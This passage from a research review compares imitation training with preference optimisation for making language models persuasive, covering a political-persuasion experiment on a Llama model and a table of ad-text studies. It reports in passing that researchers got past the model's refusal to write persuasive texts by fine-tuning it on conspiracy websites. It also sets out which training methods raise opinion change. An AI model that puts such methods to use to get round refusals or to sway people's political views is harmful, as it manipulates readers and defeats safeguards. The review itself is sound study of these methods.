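A more recent experiment found the reverse, with most of the gain coming from imitation. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages, testing its texts after each one. They first fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites, because the original model refused to write persuasive texts. They then trained it to imitate arguments from a persuasion dataset that Anthropic had published. Finally, they applied IPO, the relative of DPO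 that aims for a fixed margin between winner and loser.

They randomly assigned 835 US participants to read texts by one of these three models, texts by GPT-4, or neutral texts. Each participant read about ten political issues and gave an opinion before and after each text. All but the neutral texts were tailored to the reader's age, politics and values.

Imitating the arguments increased the average change of opinion by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy-trained model (p = 0.006). IPO added 0.03, which was not significant (p = 0.81). With about 175 people in each group, the 95 per cent interval for IPO's contribution runs from about −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations, so IPO could have added nothing, or most of what imitation added. Dalmiere and colleagues point out that failing to find a difference does not establish that the two models are equally persuasive.

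The way IPO was trained gave it little chance to improve on the imitation model. Its pairs came from the same dataset as the imitation stage, which had used the arguments without selecting them by result. The only new information was therefore which of two arguments for a claim had been more persuasive. IPO's learning rate was also at least ten times lower than any tried for imitation. Dalmiere and colleagues chose the settings by asking another language model whether the outputs were coherent or gibberish, which may have favoured settings that changed the model very little.

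The gain from imitation is also hard to interpret. The comparison model had learned to write conspiracy web pages, so teaching it to write short arguments about a given claim might improve it even if those arguments were not especially persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the starting models could already argue competently when told to, so there was less for imitation to improve.

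The GPT-4 result is another reason for caution. Dalmiere and colleagues asked GPT-4 to be persuasive and gave it the same personal details, but its texts changed opinions no more than the neutral ones did. Earlier studies had found GPT-4 persuasive under similar conditions. The effects of training also varied with participants' initial opinions, which violated an assumption of the planned analysis, and the team had not preregistered the plan.

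### The comparisons side by side

In the table, $d$ is a difference in standard deviations, and "points" are points on the 100-point opinion scale.

| Study | What the imitation model copied | The alternative | Result | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Rewrites by a larger model and contractors, not selected by clicks | PPO on a reward model fitted to 7 million CTR pairs | CTR 6.7% higher than with imitation | Only the optimised model had click data; its advertisers ran more ad variations |
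| *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* | The generated title with the highest CTR for each product | DPO on generated winners and human-written losers | CTR compared with human titles: imitation +0.92%, DPO +3.48%, weighted DPO +4.76% | DPO used more winning titles, and possibly a different starting model |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | About 9,000 persuasive conversations | A reward model choosing from 12 replies at each turn | Imitation +0.26 points, reward model +2.32 points | The reward model had more data, a stronger judge and 12 drafts per reply |
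| Dalmiere and colleagues | Arguments from a persuasion dataset, not selected by result | IPO after imitation, on pairs from the same dataset | Imitation $d$ = 0.30; IPO added $d$ = 0.03 | IPO had a much lower learning rate; the starting model had trained on conspiracy websites |
| Zeng and colleagues | Winning subject lines, 60% of them from the old method | A reward model choosing between ChatGPT's line and the old one | Visits +1%; no user test of the imitator | The two methods used different generators, and only the reward model could fall back on the old line |
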